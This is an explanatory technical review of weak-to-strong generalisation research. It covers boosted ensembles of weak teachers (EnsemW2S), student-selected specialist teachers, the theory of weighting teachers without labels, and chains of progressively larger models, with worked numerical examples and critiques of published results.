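EnsemW2S, Agrawal and colleagues' method, treats every token of an answer as a separate example. It starts from a pretrained weak model, a set of questions with correct answers, and a set of unlabelled questions for the student. The weak models it trains are called experts.

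1. Give every token in the correct answers the same weight, 1/n, where n is the total number of answer tokens.
2. Have the pretrained model predict each answer token from the question and the correct tokens before it. The share it gets wrong is e_pre.
3. Draw n tokens at random, with replacement, according to their weights. Training on isolated tokens would be very inefficient, so the method puts the sampled tokens back into their answers and masks the others. The expert still reads the masked tokens as context, but they don't count towards its training loss.
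4. Train a new expert on this sample. Its weighted error, e_t, is the total weight of the answer tokens it predicts wrongly, again with the correct earlier tokens in view.
5. If e_t is at least as large as e_pre, stop adding experts.
6. Otherwise, give the expert a model weight α_t = log((1 − e_t)/e_t) + log(e_pre/(1 − e_pre)).
7. Multiply the weight of each token that the expert got wrong by exp(α_t), rescale all the weights to sum to 1, and return to step 3 until there are enough experts.
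8. To label a new question, have every expert produce a probability distribution over the next token. Multiply each distribution by the expert's model weight, add them up, rescale, and draw the token. Add that token to the answer and repeat.

The second term of the model weight replaces SAMME's log(K − 1). Suppose the pretrained model gets 60% of tokens wrong, so e_pre is 0.6 and the second term is log 1.5, or 0.405. An expert with a weighted error of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.405 + 0.405 = 0.81, and one with an error of 0.5 gets 0 + 0.405 = 0.405. The better expert's vote counts twice as much, compared with about 4% more under SAMME. An expert that is no better than the pretrained model would get a weight of zero.

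The update in step 7 has the same effect as in AdaBoost. In the example with e_t = 0.4, the wrong tokens' weights grow by a factor of exp(0.81) = 2.25, so their total rises from 0.4 to 0.9, while the right tokens' total stays at 0.6. After rescaling, the wrong tokens carry 60% of the weight, which is e_pre. Their share equals e_pre for any e_t. The latest expert therefore does no better on the new weights than the pretrained model did at the start, and the next expert has to learn something different to avoid the stopping rule. If e_pre is 0.5, the procedure reduces to AdaBoost.

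Suppose that in step 8 two experts have model weights of 0.81 and 0.41 and assign probabilities of 30% and 90% to the same token. The combined probability is (0.81 × 0.3 + 0.41 × 0.9)/1.22, or about 50%, whereas a plain average would be 60%. Because all the experts extend one shared answer, the method doesn't need to align answers of different lengths. Early mistakes are still a problem, because a wrong token enters every expert's context and the weighted errors are measured only where the earlier tokens were correct.

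On multiple-choice questions, the method picks the option closest to the generated answer, measured by likelihood. The student then trains on the questions the experts labelled. In the main experiments it also trains on the experts' own correctly labelled questions, which Burns and colleagues did not give their students.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried combining the experts' raw scores (logits) instead of their probabilities, but this gave no improvement. Weighting short windows of up to 16 tokens made little difference, and weighting whole answers worked less well than weighting single tokens.

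### What the training-error theorem guarantees

Agrawal and colleagues prove a bound on the experts' combined error on the training tokens. Each expert multiplies the bound by a factor that is below 1 whenever e_t is below e_pre, so the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of experts. Rearranged, the factor in the appendix is:

Factor = ((1 − e_t)/(1 − e_pre))^(1 − e_pre) × (e_t/e_pre)^(e_pre)

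In the main text, the factor is the rescaling constant from the weight update. This is a mistake because that constant is never below 1, and the appendix corrects it.

The theorem in the main text assumes that tokens are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on each other. According to the appendix, the training bound doesn't need this assumption. Independence matters for the step from training tokens to new text, and for that step the appendix gives a version that allows dependent tokens and adds a term that shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

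The requirement that e_t be below e_pre is a more serious difficulty. According to the appendix, the formulas become those of SAMME when e_pre equals 1 − 1/K. But Mukherjee and Schapire proved that in that case no algorithm can guarantee a falling training error with more than two labels, so the theorem cannot hold in general.

The gap in the proof is its assumption that a token's "margin" is zero or negative whenever the vote goes wrong. The margin is the vote for the right token minus (1 − e_pre)/e_pre times the votes for wrong ones. Suppose e_pre is 0.8 and five experts have equal votes. If two choose the right token and three agree on the same wrong one, the vote is wrong, but the margin is 2 − 3/4 = 1.25. The assumption holds if e_pre is 0.5 or less, in which case every expert must be right on more than half of the weighted tokens. Above 0.5, the guarantee can fail when experts share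 a mistake.

Even where the bound holds, it is too loose to be of much use with five experts. With e_pre = 0.5 and experts at e_t = 0.4, the factor is 0.98, so the bound after five experts is still 90%. Any case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

### Results with Qwen2.5

In the main experiments, the experts were copies of Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. Agrawal and colleagues used at most five experts and chose the number using a validation set with correct labels. They tested on ARC (school science questions), Quartz (questions about how one quantity affects another) and Math-mc (multiple-choice mathematics).

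For the random split, the experts trained on one half of each dataset and labelled the other. For the hard split, they trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones. Experts and students trained on Math-mc also took three mathematics tests from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. All scores are percentages:

| Test | One expert | Ensemble | Student of one expert | Student of ensemble | Strong ceiling |
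|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random split | 54.02 | 57.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 |
| Quartz, random split | 81.25 | 85.20 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 |
| Math-mc, random split | 61.74 | 64.00 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 |
| ARC, hard | 43.00 | 45.76 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 |
| Quartz, hard | 80.99 | 82.02 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 |
| Math-mc, hard | 33.00 | 37.00 | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 |
| MMLU, elementary | 71.43 | 73.28 | 73.91 | 76.19 | 75.66 |
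| MMLU, high school | 50.00 | 53.00 | 52.59 | 53.70 | 54.00 |
| MMLU, college | 33.00 | 37.00 | 46.00 | 47.00 | 47.50 |

The student trained by the ensemble beat the student trained by one expert on all nine tests, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain on the random splits was on Quartz, from 84.95% to 88.10%, which left the student 0.68 points below the ceiling. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so each gain of about a point is uncertain, though the consistent improvement across all nine tests is encouraging.

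On all three random splits, the ensemble alone scored slightly higher than the 7B student supervised by one expert. However, using the ensemble in place of the student takes substantial compute, because every expert has to run for each token.

The correctly labelled questions account for part of the students' scores. Trained on those questions alone, the 7B model scored 83.47% on the random split of Quartz. The single expert's labels added 1.5 points to this, and the ensemble's added 4.6. On the random split of Math-mc, the model scored 62.90% with or without the single expert's labels, while the ensemble's labels added 2.1 points.

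Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In the main table, a single 3B expert scores 33.00% on hard Math-mc questions, but another table in the paper gives 50.16% for the same model and test. The main table's Math-mc scores for the expert and the ensemble, 33.00% and 37.00%, are the same as its college mathematics scores, so they may well be a copying error.

The text also reports that the student gained 1.17 points on hard Math-mc questions, but the table shows a gain of 3.88 (59.74 − 55.86). The 3.88 is probably right, because 1.17 is the student's distance from the ceiling (60.91 − 59.74). The text also swaps the students' gains on elementary and high-school mathematics. None of this affects the Quartz results, but the Math-mc expert scores are unreliable.

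### How the baseline changes PGR

When the weak supervisor is an ensemble, PGR can be measured from either the score of one expert or the score of the whole ensemble.

On the random split of Quartz, the student of one expert has a PGR of (84.95 − 81.25)/(88.78 − 81.25), or 49%. If the starting point stays at 81.25, the student of the ensemble has a PGR of 91%. But this student's supervisor was the ensemble, which already scored 85.20%. Measured from there, PGR is (88.10 − 85.20)/(88.78 − 85.20), or 81%. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

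| Test | Student of one expert | Student of ensemble, from one expert | Student of ensemble, from ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random split | 51% | 87% | 71% |
| Quartz, random split | 49% | 91% | 81% |
| Math-mc, random split | 28% | 79% | 53% |
| ARC, hard | 29% | 45% | 17% |
| Quartz, hard | 35% | 73% | 67% |

On hard ARC questions, boosting raises PGR from 29% to 45% when measured from one expert, but lowers it to 17% when measured from the ensemble. The student's accuracy is 46.67% in both cases.

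Measuring PGR from a fixed starting point shows whether the whole procedure, boosting included, produces a better student, while measuring it from the ensemble's own score shows how far the student went beyond the labels it received. On the random split of Quartz, the student trained by one expert exceeded its supervisor by 3.70 points, and the student trained by the ensemble exceeded its supervisor by only 2.90. PGR still rose from 49% to 81%, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling had shrunk from 7.53 points to 3.58. Better labels therefore explain the student's improvement, and there is no sign that the student became better at correcting its supervisor.

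The suspect Math-mc score shows how sensitive PGR is to the weak supervisor's score. On the hard questions, the student trained by one expert has a PGR of 82% if that expert scored 33.00%, and 53% if it scored 50.16%.

### Are the unequal votes responsible?

To check the weighting, Agrawal and colleagues combined five models with equal votes. Equal voting beat a single model in six of twelve comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point, and did worse in the other six. Accuracy fell most with the 3B models. On the random split of Quartz, five models with equal votes scored 76.02%, compared with 81.25% for a single model and 85.20% for EnsemW2S.

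This suggests that just adding models is not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the unequal votes. EnsemW2S could use fewer than five experts if fewer did better on the validation set, whereas the equal vote always included five. If the later models were poor, as they were in Sang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, leaving them out could explain much of the difference.

A larger set of runs with Pythia, an older model family, gives another reason for doubt. These runs covered 15 pairs of models and used two to five experts. The voting weights were mostly between 9 and 11. For example, one expert with 70 million parameters had a weight of 10.81, and the reported weight for an ensemble of five was 10.66. So the experts' votes must have counted almost equally, which is the problem the new formula was meant to solve.

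On the random split of Quartz, all 15 Pythia students nevertheless did better with an ensemble than with one expert, by an average of 1.4 points, although many scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. These students trained only on the experts' labels, so the improvement did not come from correctly labelled questions.

More accurate labels don't explain the improvement either. The experts' accuracy on the student's training questions hardly changed, with an average difference of about zero across the 15 pairs. On the hard split, the ensemble's labels were less accurate than the single expert's in 12 of the 15 pairs, yet 13 of the 15 students improved. The ensembles predicted individual tokens of the correct answers better, so their answers may have been more useful as training text even when they led to the wrong option. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

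## Choosing which weak teacher to trust for which student

Boosting weights each teacher's vote by its accuracy on correctly labelled examples. The weight is the same for every question and every student trained on the labels. This can waste a teacher that is poor overall but good at one kind of question, and it relies on the most accurate teacher being the best one for every student.

Experiments in distillation, where a model trains on another model's answers, give some reason to doubt this assumption. One experiment in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The strongest teacher scored 27.0 on CL-bench, a benchmark of learning from context, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of any student, despite reasoning at about the same length as its teacher. The best student scored 22.8 and had a mid-ranked teacher. *Which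 Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) covers 55 pairings of 11 teachers with five students, and the students' mathematics scores varied significantly from pair to pair. Neither experiment was designed to test weak-to-strong generalisation.

### Letting the student pick a specialist

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, let the student choose a teacher for each example. Their teachers form levels, with one generalist at the top and a growing number of specialists below it, each covering a smaller part of the subject. The teachers stay fixed, and only the student learns:

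1. Train the student on the generalist's labels.
2. Move down a level and have every specialist there label every example.
3. Treat the student's current answer as a stand-in for the correct one, and assign each example to the specialist that best supports that answer.
4. Discard labels that fail two consistency checks.
5. Train the student on the remaining labels, then return to step 2 for the next level.

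In step 3, the method picks the specialist z with the largest value of

p(z | x) × p(ŷ | x, z)

where x is the example and ŷ is the student's answer. The first factor is the chance that the example belongs to that specialist's area, which can come from a classifier or simply be equal for all specialists. The second is the probability that the specialist gives to the student's answer. Liu and Alahi compare the procedure to expectation-maximisation, a standard way of estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. Knowing the correct labels would make it easy to find the right specialist, and knowing the right specialist would give better labels, so the method alternates between the two guesses.

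The chosen specialist can still disagree with the student, even though the student's guess helps decide which specialist is chosen. Suppose one specialist knows dogs, another knows vehicles, and the student mistakes a beagle for a basset hound. The dog specialist finds this guess more plausible than the vehicle specialist does, so it gets the picture and may label it "beagle". The student's guess only had to fall within the right specialist's area. But if the student mistakes a wolf for a husky, and a different specialist covers wolves, the picture may go to a teacher that cannot give the right answer.

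The consistency checks in step 4 use an additional "local" student for each specialist, trained on that specialist's labels alone. The first check compares the specialist's label with the local student's prediction, and the second compares the local student's prediction with the main student's. In the experiments, Liu and Alahi counted predictions as consistent if they agreed within the top three classes. A common alternative ranks labels by how much the student disagrees with them and removes a share equal to the estimated error rate. This requires a good estimate of the error rate, which is hard to get when nobody can check the labels.

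### What the vision experiments found

The weak teachers used image features from AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the student used features from the much stronger DINOv2. Both classified images with a single linear layer on top of these features. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, Liu and Alahi split the training data by class to create two specialist teachers with 500 classes each, then four with 250 and eight with 125. The student trained on 40,000 images and was tested on another 10,000.

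When the researchers used the correct answers to assign each image to its specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than five percentage points. When the student assigned the images instead, the improvement was about two-thirds as large. With eight specialists and both consistency checks, the method beat training on a single generalist by more than 15% in PGR.

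The second dataset, DomainNet, contains six styles of picture, such as sketches, clip art and photographs. Using six specialists, one for each style, improved PGR over the generalist by 17% with single-class labels and by 14% with full sets of probabilities. Removing suspect labels helped in every ImageNet setting, and on DomainNet it made going from two specialists to six especially helpful.

The ImageNet result partly reflects how Liu and Alahi made the specialists. A teacher that covers only 125 classes cannot output any of the other 875, so assigning it a picture from one of its classes already rules out most of the wrong labels. DomainNet is a better test in this respect, because knowing that a picture is a sketch gives little information about what it shows.

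Choosing one teacher has the clearest advantage over combining them all among the ImageNet specialists, where a majority vote would do badly because seven of the eight cannot name the right class. But unlike voting, this method lets the student's beliefs determine both which teacher labels an example and which labels are kept, so a confident mistake by the student can block the label that would correct it. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on image classifiers, leaving open whether it works for language tasks and reward modelling.

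### Learning one weight for each teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a less drastic form of selection. Its method, RAVEN, combines all the weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while the student trains. It is meant for cases where the student's examples differ from the ones the weak models trained on. In these cases, ordinary weak-to-strong training often produced students worse than their teachers.

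RAVEN reportedly outperformed other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar data and did at least as well on familiar data. The tests covered images, text classification and human preferences. RAVEN gave higher weights to more accurate weak models.

The weighted sum of losses described earlier shows how this kind of learning can find good teachers without correct labels. Suppose training adjusts the teachers' weights as well as the student, while keeping the sum of the weights at one. If the student's loss is 0.3 on one teacher's labels and 0.9 on another's, moving weight to the first teacher reduces the total. The weights therefore shift towards the teachers whose labels the student predicts best. These will be the accurate teachers if the student's own answers are already fairly accurate, but otherwise they may just be the teachers that are easiest to imitate.

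### The part of an error that reaches the student

Li and Cai ask how best to weight the teachers if their errors were fully known. They study students that are linear in their labels, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set. One example is a linear layer trained by least squares on fixed features. Such a student fits its labels as closely as its features allow, so it copies the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and loses the rest.

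With squared error, the two parts add up:

Teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

Student's error = inherited part + A

Here A is the part of the correct answer that the student cannot represent, even with perfect labels. The student does better than its labels when it filters out an amount of the teacher's error larger than A. Suppose A is 2 and the teacher's total error is 5. If the student inherits 1 of that error and filters out 4, its own error is 3. If it inherits 4 and filters out 1, its error is 6, even though the teacher is just as accurate.

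For example, let u and v be features of each data point that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their product averages zero, so the mean square of a·u + b·v is a² + b². Suppose a student can represent u but not v. One teacher's error is u + v, with a mean square of 2, and another's is 2v, with a mean square of 4. The first teacher has half the mean squared error, but its student inherits the error u, while the second teacher's student inherits no error.

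Averaging can fail for the same reason. If two teachers have errors u + v and u − v, averaging their labels leaves only u and halves the error. The student gains nothing, because it would have inherited only u from either teacher. This may be why bagging GPT-2 small improved the labels but not the largest student, though nobody has tested this explanation in that case.

Weighting teachers by their own errors can therefore leave the student with far more error than necessary. For example, two teachers might have uncorrelated errors. The first teacher's error consists of 0.01 that the student inherits and 100 that it filters out. The second teacher's error consists of 1 that the student inherits and 0.01 that it filters out. The weights that make the combined labels most accurate put 99% on the second teacher, while the best weights for the student put 99% on the first. In Li and Cai's formulas,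 the accuracy-based weights leave the student with an inherited error of about 0.98, compared with 0.0099 for the best weights. With more extreme errors, this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the weights

In practice, nobody knows which part of a teacher's error the student will inherit, because measuring an error requires the correct answer. Li and Cai prove that this can make it impossible to find the best weights, even with unlimited unlabelled examples and any number of trial students.

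Their main example has two teachers:

g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The student can represent u and z but not v. The correct answer is either f₊ = u/2 + v or f₋ = −(u/2 + v).

Put weight t on g₁ and 1 − t on g₂. The mixed labels are (4t − 2)u + z + (2t − 1)v. The student drops the v term and learns (4t − 2)u + z. If the correct answer is f₊, the student's error is

(4t − 2)u + z − u/2 − v = (4t − 5/2)u + z − v

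which has a mean square of (4t − 5/2)² + 2. This is smallest when 4t = 5/2, so the best weights are 5/8 on the first teacher and 3/8 on the second. If the correct answer is f₋, the mean squared error is (4t − 3/2)² + 2, and the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8.

| Weight on g₁ | Student's error if f₊ is correct | Student's error if f₋ is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| 5/8 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
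| 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The examples, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical in the two cases, so any calculation based on them gives the same weights in both and is wrong in at least one. Weighting the teachers equally is the safest choice, and gives a loss 0.25 higher than the best weights in either case. No method without correct labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss across the two. This is a decent argument for plain averaging when there are no correct labels, at least if the teachers look symmetrical, as they do here.

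The weights that make the mixed labels most accurate differ slightly from the weights that are best for the student. If f₊ is correct, the most accurate mixture puts 0.7 on g₁ rather than 5/8, because maximising accuracy also means reducing the error in v, which the student discards.

Knowing how accurate each teacher is isn't enough to choose between them either. In a second example, one teacher always answers u and the other always answers v, while the correct answer is u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. Both teachers have an error of 5 in both cases. If weights cannot be negative, a student that can represent only multiples of u − v + 2z should train entirely on the first teacher when the correct answer contains +2z, and entirely on the second when it contains −2z. The right teacher gives the student an error of 4.83, the wrong one gives 7.5, and equal weights give 6.

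Agreement between teachers cannot supply the missing information. Comparing their labels shows how their errors differ but not what error they share. If every teacher is wrong by the same amount, their labels are the same as they would be if the correct answer had shifted by that amount and the teachers were right. This shared error can change which weights are best, unlike the constant bias in a simple average.

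Co-supervised learning and RAVEN may still work despite the theorem. Li and Cai allow any number of trial students, but these students get information about the correct answer only from the weak labels. A pretrained model may already have a good deal of that information. Methods that use the student to evaluate its teachers depend on this, and we cannot tell from unlabelled examples alone whether that dependence is justified.

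### How many correct labels it takes

A small number of correct labels can supply what is missing. In the main example, the only relevant unknown is how strongly the correct answer depends on u. Call this c. It is the average of the correct answer times u, and it equals ½ for f₊ and −½ for f₋. The student's own dependence on u is 4t − 2, so the best weight on g₁ is

t = (2 + c)/4

If we did not know that there were only two possible answers, we could estimate c by averaging the product of the label and u over n correctly labelled examples. For f₊, each product is (u/2 + v)u = ½ + uv, with variance 1, so the estimate adds 1/n to the student's error on average. With four labels the added error is 0.25, the same as with equal weights, and with 100 labels it falls to 0.01.

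With m teachers, there are m possible students, one trained on each teacher's labels. Choosing weights depends only on how the correct answer relates to the differences between these students, and at most m − 1 of those differences are independent. Li and Cai prove the following bound:

Expected extra error ≤ V·d/n

V is a bound on the mean squared size of the correct labels, and d measures how many of the differences between teachers remain unresolved. If nothing more is known, d is the number of independent differences. Going from two to nine teachers can therefore raise d from 1 to 8 and require eight times as many correct labels for the same precision. Adding an exact copy of a teacher requires no extra labels. The student's size does not appear separately in the formula. Li and Cai show that no method can improve on the d/n rate in the worst case.

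We can resolve some differences without correct labels if we know exactly how each teacher's training turned the correct answers into its predictions. We have equations for this for simple regressions but not for language models, so the practical method for language models is stacking, which means training a student on each teacher's labels and then fitting a mixture of the students to a set of correct labels.

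Another shortcut is to assume that each teacher's labels are a scaled copy of the correct answer plus an error unrelated to what the other teachers' students learn. With three or more teachers, this leaves only one number to estimate from correct labels. Unlabelled data cannot confirm the assumption. Older methods that infer labellers' accuracy from how much they agree, such as FlyingSquid, rely on similar assumptions.

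Random sampling can also miss rare kinds of examples. A type of question that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 correct labels. If the choice of teacher matters mainly for such questions, the labels may not help with that choice.

### Simulations and the limits of linear students

Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data and mostly check the size of the effects the theory predicts. In 2,000 simulated groups of ten teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed in random directions. It fell to 0.34 when teachers differed more sharply in how much of their error the student would inherit. Li and Cai leave open which case real teachers resemble.

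Other simulations varied d, the number of unresolved differences. As d rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the extra error, multiplied by the number of correct labels and divided by the noise variance, rose from 2.16 to 4.27 to 8.65, nearly in proportion to d, as in the formula. The best weights also mattered. With 512 teachers, the same measure was 7.11 when a single teacher was best and 511 when the best mixture used all of them. A limited set of correct labels may therefore be enough to find one good teacher in a large group but not to tune the whole mixture.

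Correct labels can also be used to check whether a student will improve at all on the weak labels it is trained on. In one simulation, about 100 to 110 correct labels were enough to tell, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake, even for 256 identical teachers. For independent teachers, the number needed rose from 175 with two teachers to 749 with 256.

The theory covers only squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels. It also assumes that training settings are fixed in advance, so it does not cover regularisation or stopping times adjusted to suit each mixture. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model is nonlinear, so training one model on mixed labels may not give the same result as mixing several trained models. The exact formulas therefore may not apply to language models, but the examples still show that no rule based on accuracy or agreement alone is always right.

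Even among linear students, error divides exactly into inherited and filtered parts only for plain least squares. A regularised student, which shrinks its predictions towards zero, can benefit from a teacher whose answers are too far from zero. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the student predicts half of its teacher's answer. The student is then correct if its teacher answers 2, but predicts 0.5 if its teacher answers correctly. For such students, the score from training on correct labels is therefore not an upper limit.

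A team with enough correct labels to weight its teachers could also train the student directly on those labels. Li and Cai find that weak teachers are worth having when correct labels are few compared with the complexity of the task and the best mixture of teachers is close to the truth. In one simulation with a 50-dimensional student, the task depended mainly on a few of the student's features. Well-tuned training on correct labels alone overtook the weighted teachers after a few dozen labels, or after a few hundred when the teachers' exact training rules were known.

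## Passing labels up a chain of larger models

Researchers can also place models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the strong student. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping:

1. Order the models by size, from the weak supervisor (model 1) to the strong student.
2. Have model 1 label a set of examples, and fine-tune model 2 on those labels.
3. Have the fine-tuned model 2 produce new labels, and fine-tune model 3 on them.
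4. Continue until the strong student has trained on the labels of the model just below it.

Before weak-to-strong experiments began, alignment researchers had proposed this idea, in which people would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a more capable one, and so on.

### When several small steps beat one jump

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 50%, three larger models have strong ceilings of 60%, 70% and 80%, and PGR is 20% at every step. Each student then closes a fifth of the gap between its teacher's score and its own ceiling:

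| Student | Teacher's score | Strong ceiling | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 50.0% | 60% | 52.0% |
| Model 3 | 52.0% | 70% | 55.6% |
| Model 4 | 55.6% | 80% | 60.5% |

To match the chain, training model 4 directly on model 1's labels would have to close 10.5 points of a 30-point gap, which is a PGR of 35%. The chain is better if direct training has a PGR below that.

The chain can therefore outperform a direct jump even if PGR doesn't fall as the gap widens. A direct jump with the same 20% PGR would reach only 56%, less than the chain, because the chain's last student has a better teacher. The direct jump does better only if PGR is much higher for large gaps than for small ones.

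This calculation assumes that any two teachers with the same score are equally good, so it probably overestimates how well the chain performs. In most experiments that measure PGR, the teacher trained on correct labels, but in a chain, every teacher after the first trained on another model's labels. These later teachers have already dropped some of the errors that were hard to copy. The errors they did copy tend to be easy to copy, so the next student may well copy them too, and PGR could fall from one link to the next.

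Inherited errors are also harder to detect. If models 2, 3 and 4 have all learned the same wrong answer from model 1, comparing them won't expose the error, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. Because the later models are more accurate overall, anyone checking their labels has less reason to suspect a mistake.

### The first chess chain

Burns and colleagues tested a chain on their chess puzzles in 2023. They put two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the final student, so each chain had three training steps. As the student grew, accuracy levelled off with direct training but kept rising with the chain. The chain improved PGR most for the largest students.

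Preliminary experiments showed only small improvements on language benchmarks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues attribute this to how PGR changed as the gap between teacher and student widened. PGR fell only in chess, where several small steps, each with a high PGR, could therefore replace one large step with a low PGR. On the other two tasks, PGR stayed about the same or rose.

The toy calculation supports this for chess, where PGR could exceed 40% for small gaps but was near zero with the smallest teachers. Three steps at 40% would take the example from 50% to 68.2%, while a direct jump with a PGR near zero would leave it close to 50%. The calculation also fits the language benchmarks, where direct training of the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. In the example, a direct jump at 50% reaches 65%, compared with 60.5% for the chain.

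Reward modelling doesn't fit so well. PGR was usually about 10%, whatever the gap. At a constant 10%, the example's chain would reach 55.6% and the direct jump only 53%, so the chain should have helped. It didn't, which suggests that PGR was lower when the teacher had itself trained on weak labels. Inherited errors would explain this. However, Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their reward-modelling chains were preliminary.

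### How far one step can go

The case for a chain is stronger if there is a limit to what one step can achieve. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved such a limit for a simple kind of network. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives a version of this limit and studies when a student can reach it.

The networks have two layers. The first is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights, and a wider network is a stronger one. The teacher learns from unlimited correct answers, which means that its only error comes from its limited width. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and trains on the teacher's outputs. Error is the mean squared error, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The limit is then

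Student's error ≥ (teacher's error)²

The student's error could be no lower than 0.01 with a teacher whose error is 0.1, and no lower than 0.81 with a teacher whose error is 0.9. This student could learn the task perfectly from correct labels, so its ceiling error is zero. PGR, calculated from errors, can therefore be at most 1 minus the teacher's error, which is 90% for the first teacher and 10% for the second. Very weak teachers allow little progress in a single step, which is at least consistent with the near-zero PGR of the smallest chess teachers.

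The reason for the square is easiest to see when the correct answer is a single pattern of one level of complexity. A teacher with error e then reproduces, on average, only a fraction 1 − e of the pattern's true size. Its error has two parts:

e = e² + e(1 − e)

The first part is the shortfall in size. The second is random variation that depends on which random features the teacher got. With e = 0.1, the parts are 0.01 and 0.09. The student learns the main pattern before most of the random variation, so it can avoid nearly all of the 0.09 if training stops at the right time. It cannot correct the shortfall, because the pattern in its training labels is too small on average.

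Oliveira and Paquette do not analyse chains, but their formulas imply that the same limit applies to a chain of such students, so the final error cannot fall below the square of the first teacher's error. In their model, each student reproduces every component of its labels at full size or smaller, so later students cannot restore what the first teacher left out.

Even a single step often falls short of the limit. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher. If the teacher is too narrow to learn the pattern, the student does essentially no better. If the correct answer combines patterns of different complexity, each may need a different stopping time, so the student's error can stay well above the square of its teacher's. The results for standard ReLU networks also rest on an approximation that simulations support but nobody has proved.

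A pretrained language model doesn't start from zero, and its pretraining could supply information missing from its teacher's labels. The limit therefore doesn't carry over to language models, but it shows that a chain needs a source of information besides the first teacher's labels, such as the students' pretraining or additional correct labels.

### A chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, tested whether a chain can pass on what the first teacher gets right without also passing on its mistakes. They told small models to answer questions in the style of a pirate, and they wanted a stronger model to learn the style but stay accurate. The small models often got the facts wrong. Falcon-7B, for example, answered that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul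 Newman.

Training directly on such answers can damage a strong model. GPT-3.5 Turbo could list several words that rhyme with "instruct", but after training on Falcon's answers, it replied to the same request in pirate style and gave no rhymes.

In the chain, GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on a small model's answers and then taught GPT-4o-mini. Another model, GPT-4o, graded GPT-4o-mini's answers from 1 to 10 for content and style. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

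| First teacher | Content, TruthfulQA | Content, AlpacaEval | Style, TruthfulQA | Style, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.29 | 7.03 | 8.47 | 8.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.79 | 6.14 | 8.42 | 8.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.12 | 4.59 | 7.87 | 7.30 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.88 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.66 |

Somerstep and colleagues concluded that the chain partly protected against the loss of accuracy but passed on too much of the weak models' error. When GPT-4o-mini trained instead on answers that a strong model had rewritten, its content scores were 7.1 to 7.6 on TruthfulQA and 8.1 to 8.3 on AlpacaEval. The chain taught style well, and with three of the four first teachers it led to higher style scores than the rewritten answers did.

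These results are a good reason to compare a chain's final student with the same model before training. GPT-3.5 Turbo already had a lot of knowledge that the small models lacked, and the first link made its answers worse before it was used as a teacher. PGR would not show this decline, because it is calculated without the untrained student's score. Somerstep and colleagues count weak-to-strong generalisation as successful only if the student performs better than it did before training.

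They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning cannot avoid this problem in a simplified regression model. Let η measure how strongly training pulls the student back towards its starting point. The student's expected error is then at least

(1/(1 + η))² × (teacher's bias)² + (η/(1 + η))² × (student's starting bias)²

plus a further term that is never negative. With no pull (η = 0), the student inherits all of the teacher's bias. With η = 1, it keeps at least a quarter of each squared bias. No choice of η removes both. In the pirate experiment, the teacher's bias corresponds to its factual mistakes and the student's starting bias to its ordinary, unpiratical style. An intermediate model faces the same trade-off, so the labels it passes on contain some mixture of the two.

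### Filtering the labels at each link

If inherited errors hold a chain back, removing wrong labels at every link should help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with a small network they call a neural trust function. It estimates whether a label is correct by using the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers the teacher computes internally as it processes text.

1. Have the teacher answer questions whose correct answers are known, and mark each answer right or wrong.
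2. Record the hidden state in the teacher's last layer at the final token of each answer.
3. Train the small network to predict from this hidden state whether the answer is right.
4. Have the teacher label new questions, and use the network to give each label a trust score between 0 and 1.
5. Keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring labels and train the student on them.

To make a chain, the student then becomes the next teacher and the procedure starts again.

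The hidden state is much more informative after the teacher has answered. In a chess test with Qwen3-0.6B, the filter's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.96 when it read the final token of the answer and 0.74 when it read the final token of the question.

In a single step, the filter worked much better than agreement between two teachers. Recovery was between 93% and 114% for all eight students across the five multiple-choice benchmarks. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student, it rose from 12.2% with unfiltered labels to 95.9% with the filter.

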